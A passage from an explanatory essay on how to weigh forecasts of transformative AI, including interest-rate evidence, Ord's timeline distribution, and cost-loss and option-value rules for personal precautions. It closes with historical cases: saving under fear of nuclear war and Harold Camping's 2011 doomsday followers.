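The stronger argument for slow change comes from outside the laboratories. Todd found that AI assisted with only 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, and that large effects on employment and GDP had not appeared by October 2026. One reason may be that people still have to check what AI produces. *The Wire* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) reports on a study in which coding agents wrote more code without increasing the amount of finished software, because human reviewers could not keep up.

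Some work cannot be done as fast as software runs. A drug trial lasts as long as patients take to respond, and a power station needs permits, materials and builders. Firms also need time to reorganise, as factories did when electricity arrived. Better AI could shorten some of these delays by designing better trials or robots, but people would first have to build and trust it.

AI may also still lack important abilities. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) lists some that Hassabis considered missing in April, including continuous learning from experience, long-term memory and reliable reasoning. And people may choose to slow down, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for in September 2026.

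This evidence supports an earlier date for automated AI research more than for changes in ordinary life. A company could replace its researchers with AI in 2027 while hospitals, schools and building sites carried on much as before. The delay before ordinary life changed would be shorter if AI designed better AI very quickly. Such a delay would be little reason to worry less about an AI takeover, which would not require firms to adopt AI first.

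### What do interest rates suggest?

Investors have money at stake, so their expectations are worth consulting. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued in 2023 that low real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates show that investors do not expect transformative AI within the next few decades.

People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect to be dead. Borrowers would then have to offer higher rates to attract savings. The argument is unusual because it applies both to AI that brings abundance and to AI that causes extinction. In a standard simplified model,

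*r* = *ρ* + *δ* + *γg*

where *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is people's impatience, *δ* is the yearly risk of extinction, *g* is the expected growth of consumption, and *γ* measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people grow richer. With *ρ* at 1%, *γ* at 1, no risk of extinction and growth of 2%, the rate is 3%. Growth of 30% would raise it to 31%. If growth stayed at 2% but extinction had a 10% chance each year, the rate would be 13%. Thirty-year real rates on American government bonds were below 2% when the three economists made their argument.

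One reply is that investors may be wrong and that nobody has much reason to correct them. Normally, a trader who knows better can make money by betting against the market. But if the trader is right about extinction, they will not be alive to spend the profits, and if they are right about abundance, the profits will arrive when extra money is least useful. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish answer that the trader could profit earlier, as soon as other investors change their minds. But the trader might have to hold a losing position for years before that happens.

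The model also assumes that savers will share in the growth. Workers who expect AI to take their jobs and enrich someone else would save more, which would push interest rates down.

A broad forecast also affects interest rates much less than a confident one. Suppose growth jumps from 2% to 30% when transformative AI arrives. If everyone knew it would arrive in 2038, the model's thirty-year rate would be about 20%. If the date followed Ord's distribution, the rate would be about 7%, because a bond is worth most to its owner if no boom has come. If transformative AI doubled growth to 4% instead, the rate would be just under 4%, which is hard to distinguish from 3%.

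Low interest rates are good evidence that investors as a group do not confidently expect explosive growth or extinction soon. They are weak evidence against the doubling of progress in Ord's definition. They also provide little evidence about whether investors are right, since skilled forecasters outside the AI industry have recently underestimated AI progress.

### A running example

Ord's distribution is a useful compromise because it gives substantial weight to both early and late dates. In his essay for Forethought, he argues that nobody should be confident in a narrow range of years when well-informed people disagree so much.

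A curve can fill the gaps between the few dates for which he gives a probability, but the values it produces are arithmetic added here, not Ord's own figures. The curve is log-normal, which means that it treats a doubling of the waiting time as an equal step wherever it occurs. Because Ord's distribution stretches much further after the median than before it, each side has its own spread. The chance of arrival within *t* years of 2026 is

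*P*(*t*) = Φ(ln(*t*/12) / *s*)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, 12 is the number of years to the median, and *s* is 1.08 before the median and 1.65 after it. For thirty years, ln(30/12) is 0.92. Dividing by 1.65 gives 0.55, and Φ(0.55) is 71%. The curve gives 21% at five years, very close to Ord's 1 in 5, but he gives no figure between 2038 and 2126 against which to check the later values.

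For comparison, the last column shows the same kind of curve fitted to forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, multiplied by the 80% chance they give of AGI arriving this century.

| Within | By | Ord | Expert panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2031 | 21% | 3% |
| 10 years | 2036 | 43% | 13% |
| 20 years | 2046 | 62% | 34% |
| 30 years | 2056 | 71% | 50% |
| 50 years | 2076 | 81% | 68% |

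The comparison is rough because the two columns describe different events. The panel's probability for the next ten years is less than a third of Ord's, but its probability for the next fifty is only about a sixth lower. On either forecast, a thirty-year-old should take seriously the possibility of radical change in her lifetime, but which forecast she believes matters a great deal if she is deciding whether to start a six-year degree.

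### If you expect to be alarmed later

Ord published his forecast in March 2026, before METR's findings at Anthropic. After those findings, Lifland's median date for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. Someone who expects more such news might wonder whether to wait for it before changing their own estimate.

In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued against waiting until very capable AI arrives to worry about it. He had noticed that people, himself included, could accept in theory that such AI was coming and still become much more worried when they saw systems of roughly the kind they had expected. If they can foresee that later worry, and it is a reasonable response to the evidence, they should already feel some of it.

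Under probability theory, a person's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely she is to hold each one. Suppose a woman gives transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving by 2031. She also thinks there is an even chance that next year's systems will rationally move her to 50%, and that otherwise she will drop to 10%. The average of 50% and 10% is 30%, so her estimate today should be 30%. If she stands by 20%, she can think it at most 40% likely that evidence will ever rationally move her to 50%.

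People need not adopt in advance whatever mood they expect to be in. Alarm can spread because friends are alarmed or a demonstration is vivid, and neither is evidence. A large change of mind also doesn't prove that someone made a mistake. Under the most aggressive of the AI Futures Project's models, the acceleration that METR's estimates imply had less than a 4% chance of happening, so the forecasters had reason to be surprised.

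Mowshowitz thinks that many people were surprised only because they had ignored earlier evidence. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he points out that six weeks earlier, a document released with one of Anthropic's models had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x. But he also worries that some people have since gone too far and now expect superintelligence in 2027.

A forecaster who keeps revising a date in the same direction may be failing to account for news he could have expected. Hassabis put AGI five to ten years away in December 2025, around 2030 in May 2026 and two to three years away in October. If he could have expected the news behind each revision, his first estimate was too late. Kokotajlo moved his dates later after 2027 came to look too early, then earlier again in 2026, which is closer to what one would expect from someone who takes in evidence as it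 arrives.

### What should change the estimate?

An observation is evidence that transformative AI is near to the extent that it is more likely if transformative AI is near than if it is far away. For example, someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that transformative AI will arrive within five years should raise that to 33% after seeing something twice as likely if it will arrive by then as if it won't. A chief executive's new forecast is weak evidence because executives would probably sound confident in either case. Another mathematical proof by AI is weaker evidence than the first few were.

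Evidence from more than one company would be much stronger. METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included, so one of the main doubts would be removed if a similar inspection at another company found a doubling. The forecast date for transformation should also move earlier if the faster pace lasted another year and extended to open-ended research, or if a leading company stopped hiring human researchers because it no longer needed them. Anthropic has promised its own analysis of its research speed, but outsiders will learn less from it if the main evidence stays secret.

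Outside the laboratories, the strongest sign of AI-driven transformation would be sustained growth in output per hour at about twice its usual rate, because that is close to the change Ord forecasts. A lasting fall in the share of people who can find any work would be another sign. A rise in long-term real interest rates would be weaker evidence, since heavy government borrowing can also raise them.

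The estimated date of transformation should move later if progress at Anthropic slows to its pace before October 2025, or if AI still cannot learn from experience after several more generations of models. It should also move later if firms keep using AI widely but finished output barely rises, because that would suggest that checking and reorganisation are the real limits. An enforced international agreement to slow development would delay transformation, however capable AI systems already were.

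If 2028 ended without a superhuman AI researcher, and nobody had slowed development, the AI Futures forecasters would have been wrong about something important. Mowshowitz says he would be surprised but not shocked. Ord's distribution would hardly change, because it puts less than 10% of its probability on the years before 2029.

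## How should over-reacting be weighed against being caught unprepared?

Someone who accepts Ord's one-in-five chance of transformative AI within five years still has to decide whether that justifies buying supplies, changing jobs or moving house. Meteorologists have worked on this kind of decision for about a century, because a fruit grower who hears of a 20% chance of frost must decide whether to protect the crop. They compare the cost of the precaution with the loss it would prevent to find the probability above which the precaution is worth taking.

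### When is a precaution worth its cost?

Suppose a precaution costs *C*, and a person who goes without it loses *L* if the disaster happens.

| | Disaster happens | No disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Take the precaution | *C* | *C* |
| Do nothing | *L* | 0 |

Someone who takes the precaution pays *C* in either case. Someone who does nothing loses *L* with probability *p*, which is a loss of *pL* on average. The precaution is cheaper on average when *C* is less than *pL*, or in other words when

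*p* > *C*/*L*

A precaution is worth taking when the probability of the loss is higher than *C*/*L*, where *C* is the cost of the precaution and *L* is the loss it would prevent. If the precaution costs a tenth of that loss, it is worth taking against any risk above 10%.

Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* traces this model to Anders Ångström's 1922 work. Carter's *Weather Forecasts, Users' Economic Expenses and Decision Strategies* (1972) credits Thompson and Brier with showing in 1955 that the rule gives the best results over many decisions. Glahn (2004), whose office was down the hall from theirs, called their paper a landmark.

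In practice, the thresholds are often low. Richardson cites Allan Murphy's estimate that the ratio for orchard owners is between 0.02 and 0.05, so they should protect their trees even when the chance of damage is only a few per cent. For gritting roads in winter, the ratio is about 0.125, so ignoring every risk below 50% would be a poor policy in both cases.

Anyone who prepares whenever the expected loss exceeds the cost of preparing will often prepare for nothing. Roulston and Smith's *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* illustrates this by assigning costs to the fable. Six villagers who each spend an hour running to help, at $10 an hour, lose $60, while the three sheep at risk are worth $600, so the boy should raise the alarm whenever he thinks there is more than a 10% chance of a wolf. If he raised every alarm at just over 10%, about nine in ten would be false. If his alarms were spread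 evenly between 10% and certainty, 45% would be false. The villagers stopped coming after two or three false alarms, although at these costs they should have continued.

Roulston and Smith also considered what happens if people respond less as false alarms become more common. In their simplest version, the best threshold for issuing a warning rises to a 58% probability, even when protection costs almost nothing. Britain's severe weather service used a threshold of 60% for its early warnings. This is a reason to be careful when warning others about AI, since an audience that has heard several wrong dates may ignore the next one. But a household doesn't need to wait for 58% before protecting itself, provided its members can tolerate being wrong most of the time.

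### Which probability belongs in the rule?

The right probability for judging a precaution is the chance of a disaster in which it would help. The chance of radical change is usually much higher, because it also includes abundance and extinction, where the precaution wouldn't help.

Richardson extends the rule to precautions that give only partial protection by counting only the part of the loss they prevent. Suppose a cyberattack would cost a household 30,000, mostly in lost wages, and stored food and water would save 10,000 of that. If the supplies cost 500, the threshold is 500/10,000, or 5%. Dividing by the full 30,000 would give 1.7% and make the supplies look like a better purchase than they are.

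Compare those supplies with a move to a remote place. All the figures are invented.

| | Supplies | Move |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 500 | 300,000 |
| Loss prevented | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Threshold probability | 5% | 30% |
| Chance of a disaster in which the step helps | 6% | 2% |
| Average loss prevented | 600 | 20,000 |
| Average result after cost | +100 | −280,000 |

The move helps only in a disaster that makes towns dangerous while leaving remote places safe and supplied, so the threshold applies to the chance of that kind of disaster, not to the chance of radical change in general. Someone who puts the chance of radical change at 60%, twice the threshold, might put the chance of such a disaster at only 2%. The family would then be paying 300,000 for protection worth 20,000.

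The 6% for the supplies also needs some care. Suppose again that a person sees a 15% chance of severe but survivable disruption during her lifetime. Supplies that keep for five years help with that disruption only if it comes in that time. On the curve fitted to Ord's distribution, about a quarter of the chance of transformative AI within fifty years falls in the first five. If disruption follows the same pattern, its chance in those five years is about 4%, just below the threshold. But the same supplies would also help in a storm or a long power cut, and if those risks add 2 percentage points, the total is 6%.

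She could also lower the threshold by eating the food before it expires and replacing it. If that cut the waste in a quiet period from 500 to 100, the threshold would fall to about 1%. Many cheap precautions are worth taking because people recover most of the cost even if nothing happens.

A family might put the loss far above 1,000,000 if the move would save their lives. At a 2% chance, the move breaks even when the loss is 15,000,000, and some families would value their lives at least that highly. But 2% is the chance of the disaster, and they would need to use the chance that they would die if they stayed and survive if they moved. If the disaster killed one in ten of the families who stayed and none of those who moved, that chance would be 0.2%, and the loss would have to reach 150,000,000 for the move to break even.

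Drastic steps can also do harm that isn't financial. Mowshowitz argues that people who are not ready for a normal future already suffer in the present, because they worry about being unready and find it harder to relate to others. They may also struggle to admit a mistake once admitting it would have dire consequences. He thinks even the shortest timelines he had seen left enough time for these problems to affect people. He considers ignoring the risk altogether less harmful than some of the reactions he has seen, although people who ignore it miss chances to help themselves and others.

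### How much preparation is enough?

The threshold helps someone decide whether to prepare, but not how much. Economists approach that question with the newsvendor model, named after a seller who must choose how many newspapers to stock each morning and cannot sell the leftovers the next day. Francis Edgeworth studied an early version in 1888, when he asked how much cash a bank should hold to cover withdrawals.

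Let *u* be the cost of having one unit too few and *o* the cost of having one too many. Let *F*(*q*) be the probability that the need turns out to be no more than *q* units. If someone already has *q* units, another one will be useful with probability 1 − *F*(*q*) and wasted with probability *F*(*q*). It is worth adding as long as (1 − *F*(*q*)) × *u* is greater than *F*(*q*) × *o*. The best stopping point is therefore where

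*F*(*q*) = *u*/(*u* + *o*)

Suppose a cyberattack has shut down a town's water supply, and nobody knows how long the repair will take. A household thinks there is a 50% chance that it will take no more than four days and an 80% chance that it will take no more than ten. If going a day without water is four times as bad as storing a day's worth that goes unused, the household should prepare for the 80th percentile of repair times, because 4/(4 + 1) = 80%. It should therefore store enough water for ten days, even though there is a 50% chance that four days' worth would be enough.

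Before any attack has happened, the same household must include the chance that it will need nothing. Suppose its estimates for the next five years look like this:

| Days of supplies needed | Chance of needing no more than this |
|---|---|
| 0 | 94% |
| 3 | 96% |
| 14 | 98% |
| 60 | 99% |

The 80th percentile is now zero days, so a household that considers a shortage only four times as bad as an excess should store nothing. If a missing day's supplies would cost 490 and an unused day's supplies 10, the stopping point would be 490/500, or 98%, and the household should store enough for two weeks. The calculation has to include the 94% chance that there will be no need at all. A household that imagines the disaster first and then covers 80% of the needs it might bring mistakenly leaves out that chance.

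The cost-loss rule is the simplest case of this formula, in which a person can buy either one unit or none. An unnecessary precaution costs *C*, and lacking a needed one costs *L* − *C*. As before, the precaution is worth buying if the chance of needing it exceeds *C*/*L*.

In the model, every missing unit does the same harm. That is unrealistic for food and water, since the first day without them is unpleasant but the fifth may be dangerous. When long shortages are much worse than short ones, it makes sense to store more than the formula gives. In experiments on this kind of problem, people tend to choose amounts too close to the average need and to whatever they needed last time. A household that prepares for AI in the same way might buy too much after an alarming month and let its supplies run out after a quiet year.

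### How much should someone discount slow projects?

Losing time can matter more than losing money. Someone who spends years on a project may find that AI has changed the world before the project brings any benefit. But avoiding every long project may mean giving up a great deal to prepare for a change that comes late.

In his Forethought essay, Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real impact, including the time to plan it, win a contract, write it, publish it and wait for people to read it. He used to think there was no longer enough time to write another. But he forecasts only a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI will arrive first, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have.

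In general, if *P*(*t*) is the chance that transformative AI arrives within *t* years, a project that pays off after *t* years keeps a share 1 − *P*(*t*) of its value. The table uses Ord's own figure for five years and the interpolated curve for the other periods. The last column uses the curve fitted to the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel.

| Years until the project pays off | Value kept, Ord | Value kept, expert panel |
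|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80% | 97% |
| 10 | 57% | 87% |
| 20 | 38% | 66% |
| 30 | 29% | 50% |

A two-year project keeps about 95% of its value on Ord's curve. A ten-year project has to be about 1.7 times as valuable to compete with it, and a thirty-year project more than three times as valuable. These are large discounts, but people's best options are often several times better than their second best. Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be their best about half the time after they account for AI timelines.

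The calculation treats a project as worthless if transformative AI arrives first and fully valuable if it doesn't. The discount should be smaller for work that would keep some of its value afterwards, and larger for projects whose benefits come gradually. A project that starts producing benefits after ten years and continues for another twenty keeps only about 40% of its total value on Ord's curve, because the later benefits are less likely to arrive before transformative AI does.

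Neglect is another consideration, mainly for people who want to influence how the transition goes. Ord expects more people to work on AI safety and governance later, so direct work on them now will probably achieve more than the same work in ten years. This adds to the case for quick projects, and he thinks it sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late.

Compounding growth can more than make up for the risk that a slow project finishes too late. In 2009, Ord and William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income to effective charities. It now has more than 10,000 members, and Ord believes they have thousands of times as much impact as he would have had alone. On Ord's curve, a ten-year project breaks even if its results grow by about 6% for each year of waiting, and a thirty-year project if they grow by about 4%. At 20%, a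 ten-year project would produce about six times as much, or 3.5 times after discounting for the risk of being late.

Ord's examples make compounding look more reliable than it is. They are Giving What We Can, his book *The Precipice*, and the field of AI governance, which Allan Dafoe was trying to found when he and Ord met ten years ago. All three succeeded, but most new organisations, fields and books never grow like that. Someone starting a slow project should base their plans on the growth they can expect on average, allowing for the chance that it fails.

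Long projects also need to work in a world that may have changed by the time they finish. Ord points out that if transformative AI arrives in 2035, different governments may be in power, different companies may be in the lead, and the public may feel much more strongly about AI. A plan that depends on influencing today's leading company could fail even if there is plenty of time to carry it out. Training students or doing foundational research would depend less on who is in charge.

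### Should someone act now or wait for more information?

In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a wilderness when nobody yet knows how valuable it will be to future generations. Developers who wait can still build later, but once they build, nobody can restore the wilderness. Waiting therefore has an additional value that standard cost-benefit calculations had left out.

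The OECD defines this "quasi-option value" as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if the result is uncertain, the commitment is hard to reverse and there is a chance to learn more. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, discusses the same problem for companies, which usually cannot recover an investment but can often postpone it. He later developed the theory in a book with Avinash Dixit. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, examined how Dixit and Pindyck's option value relates to his own. All of them were studying the benefit of keeping a choice open.

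Suppose an irreversible step costs 10 and has a 0.4 chance of paying 30, but otherwise pays nothing. Someone can take it now or wait until they know whether it will pay, but waiting will make the payoff smaller.

| Choice | Calculation | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | 0.4 × 30 − 10 | 2 |
| Wait, if the late payoff is 24 | 0.4 × (24 − 10) | 5.6 |
| Wait, if the late payoff is 12 | 0.4 × (12 − 10) | 0.8 |

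Acting now is worthwhile on average, but waiting may be better. A person who waits spends the 10 only if the answer is favourable, which saves 6 on average. If the late payoff is 24, waiting reduces the average payoff by 2.4, which is less than the 6 saved, so waiting is better. If the late payoff is 12, the reduction is 7.2, so acting now is better. The two choices are equally good when the late payoff is 15, half the early payoff.

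The example assumes that the answer arrives in time, but Ord expects the uncertainty about AI to last until it is too late for a careful response. Suppose the late payoff is 24 but the answer may never come. Without the answer, taking the step late isn't worthwhile, because 0.4 × 24 is less than 10. Waiting is therefore worth 5.6 if the answer comes in time and nothing if it doesn't, while acting now is worth 2. So waiting is better only if the chance of a timely answer is above 2/5.6, or about 36%.

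But waiting can be better than acting now even if the news it brings won't provide certainty. Suppose next year's news is equally likely to raise the chance that the step will help from 40% to 70% or to lower it to 10%. If the chance rises, the person acts and gains 0.7 × 24 − 10, or 6.8, on average. If it falls, they do nothing and gain 0. Waiting is therefore worth 3.4 on average, compared with 2 for acting now. METR's findings at Anthropic were news of this kind. They led Lifland to move his forecast earlier, although they did not settle when the wider world would change.

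It can be sensible to wait for a particular piece of evidence, though Ord is right that people should not wait for certainty. Someone who postpones a step should be able to name what they are waiting for, when they expect it and what they will do if it doesn't come, because otherwise they could keep waiting indefinitely. For example, a person considering a drastic career change could wait six months to see whether an inspection at a second AI company also finds that progress has doubled.

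People often learn more by trying something small than by waiting. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time, whatever people decided. In the example, suppose a trial costing 1 would immediately reveal whether the step is worth taking. The average gain would be 0.4 × (30 − 10) − 1, or 7, which is better than acting now or waiting. An evening course or a month's visit to a remote place could be such a trial, if it tested the right thing.

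Doing nothing can also be irreversible. A person who turns down a job may not get another offer, and a government that leaves an industry unregulated may find it too powerful to regulate later. Option value favours whichever choice is easier to undo, which is sometimes to act.

### How far can anyone trust the answers?

All these calculations depend on guesses. Richardson's version of the rule assumes that the probabilities are reliable, meaning that rain falls on about 30% of the days when forecasters give it a 30% chance. Weather services can check this over thousands of days and correct their forecasts, but nobody can check forecasts of transformative AI this way, because it has never happened and can happen only once.

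A guess can be good enough if the decision stays the same over a wide range of inputs. The chance that the move would help is 2%, and the threshold is 30%, so the estimate would have to be fifteen times too low for the move to be worthwhile. The decision to buy supplies is much more sensitive, since a fall from 6% to 4% would change it, but a household that wrongly buys them loses at most 500. Careful estimates matter most for steps that are both expensive and close to the threshold.

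The cost of moving also varies from person to person, so two people who agree about AI can reasonably make opposite choices. Someone who works from home and already wants to live in the countryside might give up only 20,000 by moving, which would put the threshold at 2%. For someone who has to leave a good job and an ill parent, the cost might be well above 300,000.

Wealth matters too, because a large loss hurts more than many small ones that add up to the same amount. Richardson allows for this by replacing money with utility, a measure of how much an outcome matters to someone. Suppose that utility rises with the logarithm of wealth, so that losing half of one's money is equally bad whether one is rich or poor. For a household with 12,000, the threshold for the supplies is

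(ln 12,000 − ln 11,500) / (ln 12,000 − ln 2,000) = 2.4%

This is about half of the original 5%. For a family with 1,200,000, the threshold for the move falls from 30% to 16%, which is still eight times the chance that it would help. A dislike of large losses strengthens the case for cheap insurance, but it doesn't justify the move.

Carter describes a similar strategy for businesses that could not survive a run of bad luck. They allow for error in the forecast by taking protective measures even when the probability is somewhat below *C*/*L*. Carter tested the strategy on rain forecasts for Boston in the summer of 1967 and found that the ordinary rule, which calls for protection only above *C*/*L*, appeared cheaper for most cost-loss ratios. Like insurance, the extra caution costs more on average, but it may be worth it for people whom a run of losses would ruin.

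People who distrust the probabilities altogether could use minimax regret instead. Regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice would have, given what happened. The rule is to pick the choice whose largest possible regret is smallest.

| Choice | Regret if the disaster happens | Regret if it doesn't | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy supplies | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| Don't buy them | 9,500 | 0 | 9,500 |
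| Move | 0 | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| Stay | 700,000 | 0 | 700,000 |

Minimax regret also favours the supplies, but it favours the move as well, however unlikely the disaster is. In these simple cases, it always favours a precaution that costs less than half of the loss it would prevent. Someone using the cost-loss rule would make the same choice if they thought the disaster had a 50% chance of happening, so a person who uses minimax regret because they have no idea of the probability is acting as though the disaster were that likely.

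People who looked only at the worst possible cost would be even more cautious. They would take any precaution that cost less than the loss it prevented, even one that cost 999,000 to prevent a loss of 1,000,000.

Minimax regret can be a reasonable guide when the probabilities are unknown and the possible disasters are few. It is a poor guide to preparing for AI because people can imagine endless disasters. One disaster might justify moving far from cities, while another might justify living next to a hospital. A family cannot do both, so it has to judge which disaster is more likely, and that requires probabilities. Even a rough estimate that a disaster has a 1% to 5% chance of happening is enough to reject moving away from cities.

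The cost-loss rule also works poorly when the potential loss is almost unlimited, because the probability needed to justify acting then falls almost to zero. This problem seldom arises for losses on the scale of a household.

### How does hedging differ from betting on a date?

Instead of betting on one date, people can hedge by preparing for several, giving up some benefit in each case to avoid doing very badly in any of them. Ord illustrates the danger of betting with Kokotajlo's forecast for AI that can match top human experts, divided by American presidential terms. Kokotajlo gives it a 28% chance of arriving during the current term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that and 24% later. Someone who planned only for the next term, because it is the likeliest, would have a 65% chance of having the wrong plan.

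Ord recommends giving early dates somewhat more weight than their probability alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for them. He thinks governments, academics and civil society should do much more of this hedging, but he suspects that people who already work on AI risk may have gone beyond it and started to bet on an early date.

Hedging works best when the first part of an effort does the most good. Suppose someone divides their effort between work that is useful only if transformative AI arrives by 2036 and work that is useful only if it arrives later or not at all. On Ord's curve, the chances are 43% and 57%. Suppose also that the value of each kind of work is the square root of its share of the effort, so a quarter of the effort produces half the value that all of it would.

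| Share of effort for early arrival | Average value |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.43 |
| 0% | 0.57 |
| 50% | 0.71 |
| 36% (the best split) | 0.71 |

Both splits are much better than either bet, and an even split does almost as well as the best one. A person who hedges can therefore divide their effort well without knowing whether the chance of early arrival is 30% or 60%. If work for early arrival did twice as much good because the world was less prepared, the best share for it would rise from 36% to 69%, which would still leave nearly a third of the effort for later dates.

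Borrowing heavily because you expect the world to change before the debt is due is a clear example of a bet. Mowshowitz asks what someone who borrows money until 2033 intends to do if the world hasn't ended by then. On Ord's curve, there is about a 69% chance that transformative AI won't have arrived by that year. A borrower who sets aside enough to repay the loan gains little extra to spend, and one who doesn't could be in serious trouble if the change comes just a few years later than expected.

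Some choices, such as getting a medical degree or moving a family to a remote place, cannot usefully be done halfway. For these choices, people have to compare the complete options, using the discount for late payoffs and the value of waiting. They can still hedge in other parts of their lives, for example by keeping professional contacts during a risky career change.

A group can also hedge when its members don't. If some people work on urgent AI policy and others train students who will be useful in fifteen years, the group is prepared for both early and late arrival. This works for shared goals such as reducing the risk of an AI takeover, but less well for personal security. A policy researcher who plans only for an early date can rely on her colleagues to do long-term research, but not to support her in old age.

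## What happened when people expected upheaval before?

The rules for weighing a precaution assume that people act on what they believe, and earlier scares give some evidence of whether they do. During the Cold War, about half of Americans told pollsters that a world war was at least as likely as not, and some seem to have saved less as a result. In 2011, followers of an American radio preacher turned down money because they were certain the world was about to end. In 1930s Germany, most Jews had not left after almost six years of persecution, often because they had nowhere to go.

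### Did fear of nuclear war make people save less?

According to a well-known story, analysts at the RAND Corporation, an American institute that worked on nuclear strategy, did not save for retirement because they expected a nuclear war first. Even if it is accurate, an anecdote about a few people cannot show how common such behaviour was. That would take surveys and savings data.

Gallup polls at the end of 1983 found that 52% of Americans put the chance of a world war within ten years at 50% or higher. A 50% chance over ten years is about 6.7% a year. If that risk continued and a war would wipe out savings, someone who put money aside for twenty years would have only a one-in-four chance of spending it. People who believed the risk was that high had good reason to save less for the distant future.

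The economist Joel Slemrod tested whether Americans saved less when nuclear war seemed more likely. In *Post-War Capital Accumulation and the Threat of Nuclear War* (1982), he added the perceived threat of war to a standard equation for American saving. He measured the threat by the Doomsday Clock, which the editors of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* set closer to midnight when they think nuclear war is more likely. Private saving was much lower when the threat was higher. He found the same in *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (1986), using an index of press coverage. He considered neither set of tests conclusive. The editors moved the clock's hands only ten times between 1947 and 1981, so he had few separate changes in fear to study, and inflation and oil prices were changing too.

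Slemrod (1990) then compared nineteen OECD members, mostly rich countries, in *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving*, using data for 1981 to 1984. After allowing for other influences on saving, he found that a 10-point rise in the share of people who thought a world war likely went with a net private saving rate 4.1 percentage points lower.

That effect is suspiciously large. By 1989, the share of Americans who gave a world war at least even odds had fallen from 52% to 29%. If the cross-country relationship also held within one country over time, and if Gallup's question measured the same fear, that 23-point fall should have raised the American saving rate by about 9.4 points. But Americans' personal saving rate fell during the 1980s. Rising share prices and easier credit may have pushed it down, but they would have had to more than offset that large a rise.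 More likely, the fearful countries differed from the calm ones in other ways, and nineteen countries are too few to fully separate the effects of those differences from the effect of fear.

Evidence about individuals avoids some of this difficulty, because people in one country share the same tax and pension systems. In *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, Russett and Slemrod (1992) analysed telephone surveys from April and October 1990. People who said they were more afraid of nuclear war were less likely to be saving and more likely to be running their savings down. Relative to what they were already saving, they also planned to save less than calmer people did. The pattern remained after the researchers controlled for many demographic, economic and psychological differences.

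Fear may still not have caused the lower saving. Gloomy people may both fear war and see little point in saving, and the researchers could adjust only for traits they had measured. People who save little may also find it convenient to believe they have no future to save for. Between the two surveys, Iraq invaded Kuwait and the United States entered a recession, so people had new reasons to worry about both war and money.

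Fear of war probably lowered saving somewhat, though we don't know by how much. Slemrod's three kinds of evidence all support this, but he was involved in all of it, and nobody could assign fear at random. The people who saved less were poorer in the 1990s than they might have been. That does not prove they over-reacted, since a war might have come, but a 50% chance of war within ten years now looks like too high an estimate. Those who had trimmed their saving could increase it again once the fear passed.

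### What did people do when they were certain?

Harold Camping, who ran the Christian network Family Radio, predicted that the saved would rise to heaven on 21 May 2011 and everyone else would suffer for five months until God destroyed the world. Family Radio spent tens of millions of dollars on publicity, including 2,000 billboards in more than 40 countries. Followers expected money to be worthless after that date, so economists had an unusual chance to test the belief by offering people money to act against it.

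For *The Economics of Faith* (2012), Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues recruited 23 of Camping's followers outside his Bible study in California in the two weeks before the date. For comparison, they recruited 29 Seventh-day Adventists, who also expect a day of judgement but reject attempts to date it. Each person chose between $5 immediately and various sums of up to $500 payable four weeks later, after the predicted date. A coin toss and a random draw then determined whether a choice counted and which sum was on offer, which gave people a reason to state truthfully the smallest later payment they would accept.

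All but one of Camping's followers preferred $5 now to $500 later, and the exception wanted at least $200 to wait. The typical Adventist would give up $5 now for $7 later.

The researchers used these choices to estimate how certain the followers were. If people who expect life to go on as usual value $7 in four weeks the same as $5 now, they would value $500 in four weeks at about $357 now. Someone who prefers $5 now to $500 in four weeks must therefore think the chance of life going on is below 5/357, or 1.4%, and so be at least 98.6% sure of the prophecy. Someone only 90% sure would have waited for anything above $70.

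The followers made these choices privately, so it is less likely that they were claiming the belief merely to please their friends. They also seem to have trusted the researchers to pay, since similar Adventists agreed to wait for the money. The researchers varied the chance that a choice would count, from 6% to 50%, and found no sign that people were less certain when their belief was more likely to cost them money. But with 23 people, they could have missed a moderate effect.

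The sample was also far from random. About half of those approached declined after reading the consent form. Some refused because the study seemed like gambling or like work on a holy day, so the strictest believers may have been the most likely to decline. The followers who took part were certain enough to give up a chance of $500, but that doesn't prove they would have given up a career.

Some followers gave up much more. Augenblick and colleagues note press reports of followers emptying their bank accounts or winding down businesses, and several participants in their experiment described similar decisions. Robert Fitzpatrick, a retired New York transit worker, told reporters he had spent about $140,000 of his savings on advertisements for the prophecy. When the predicted hour passed, he was in Times Square and could not explain why nothing had happened.

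The researchers had promised anonymity and could not contact most of the others again, so what became of them is unknown. Instead, the researchers read 1,538 messages that people had posted on an online forum in the month before the date and the month after. Two hours after the predicted time, the forum's moderator posted a 6,600-word essay proposing midnight in Jerusalem instead. When midnight passed, another member suggested that the calculation had ignored daylight saving time. The revisions continued until Camping announced on 23 May that a spiritual judgement had taken place. He still expected the world to end in October, but in 2012 he admitted he had been wrong to name a date.

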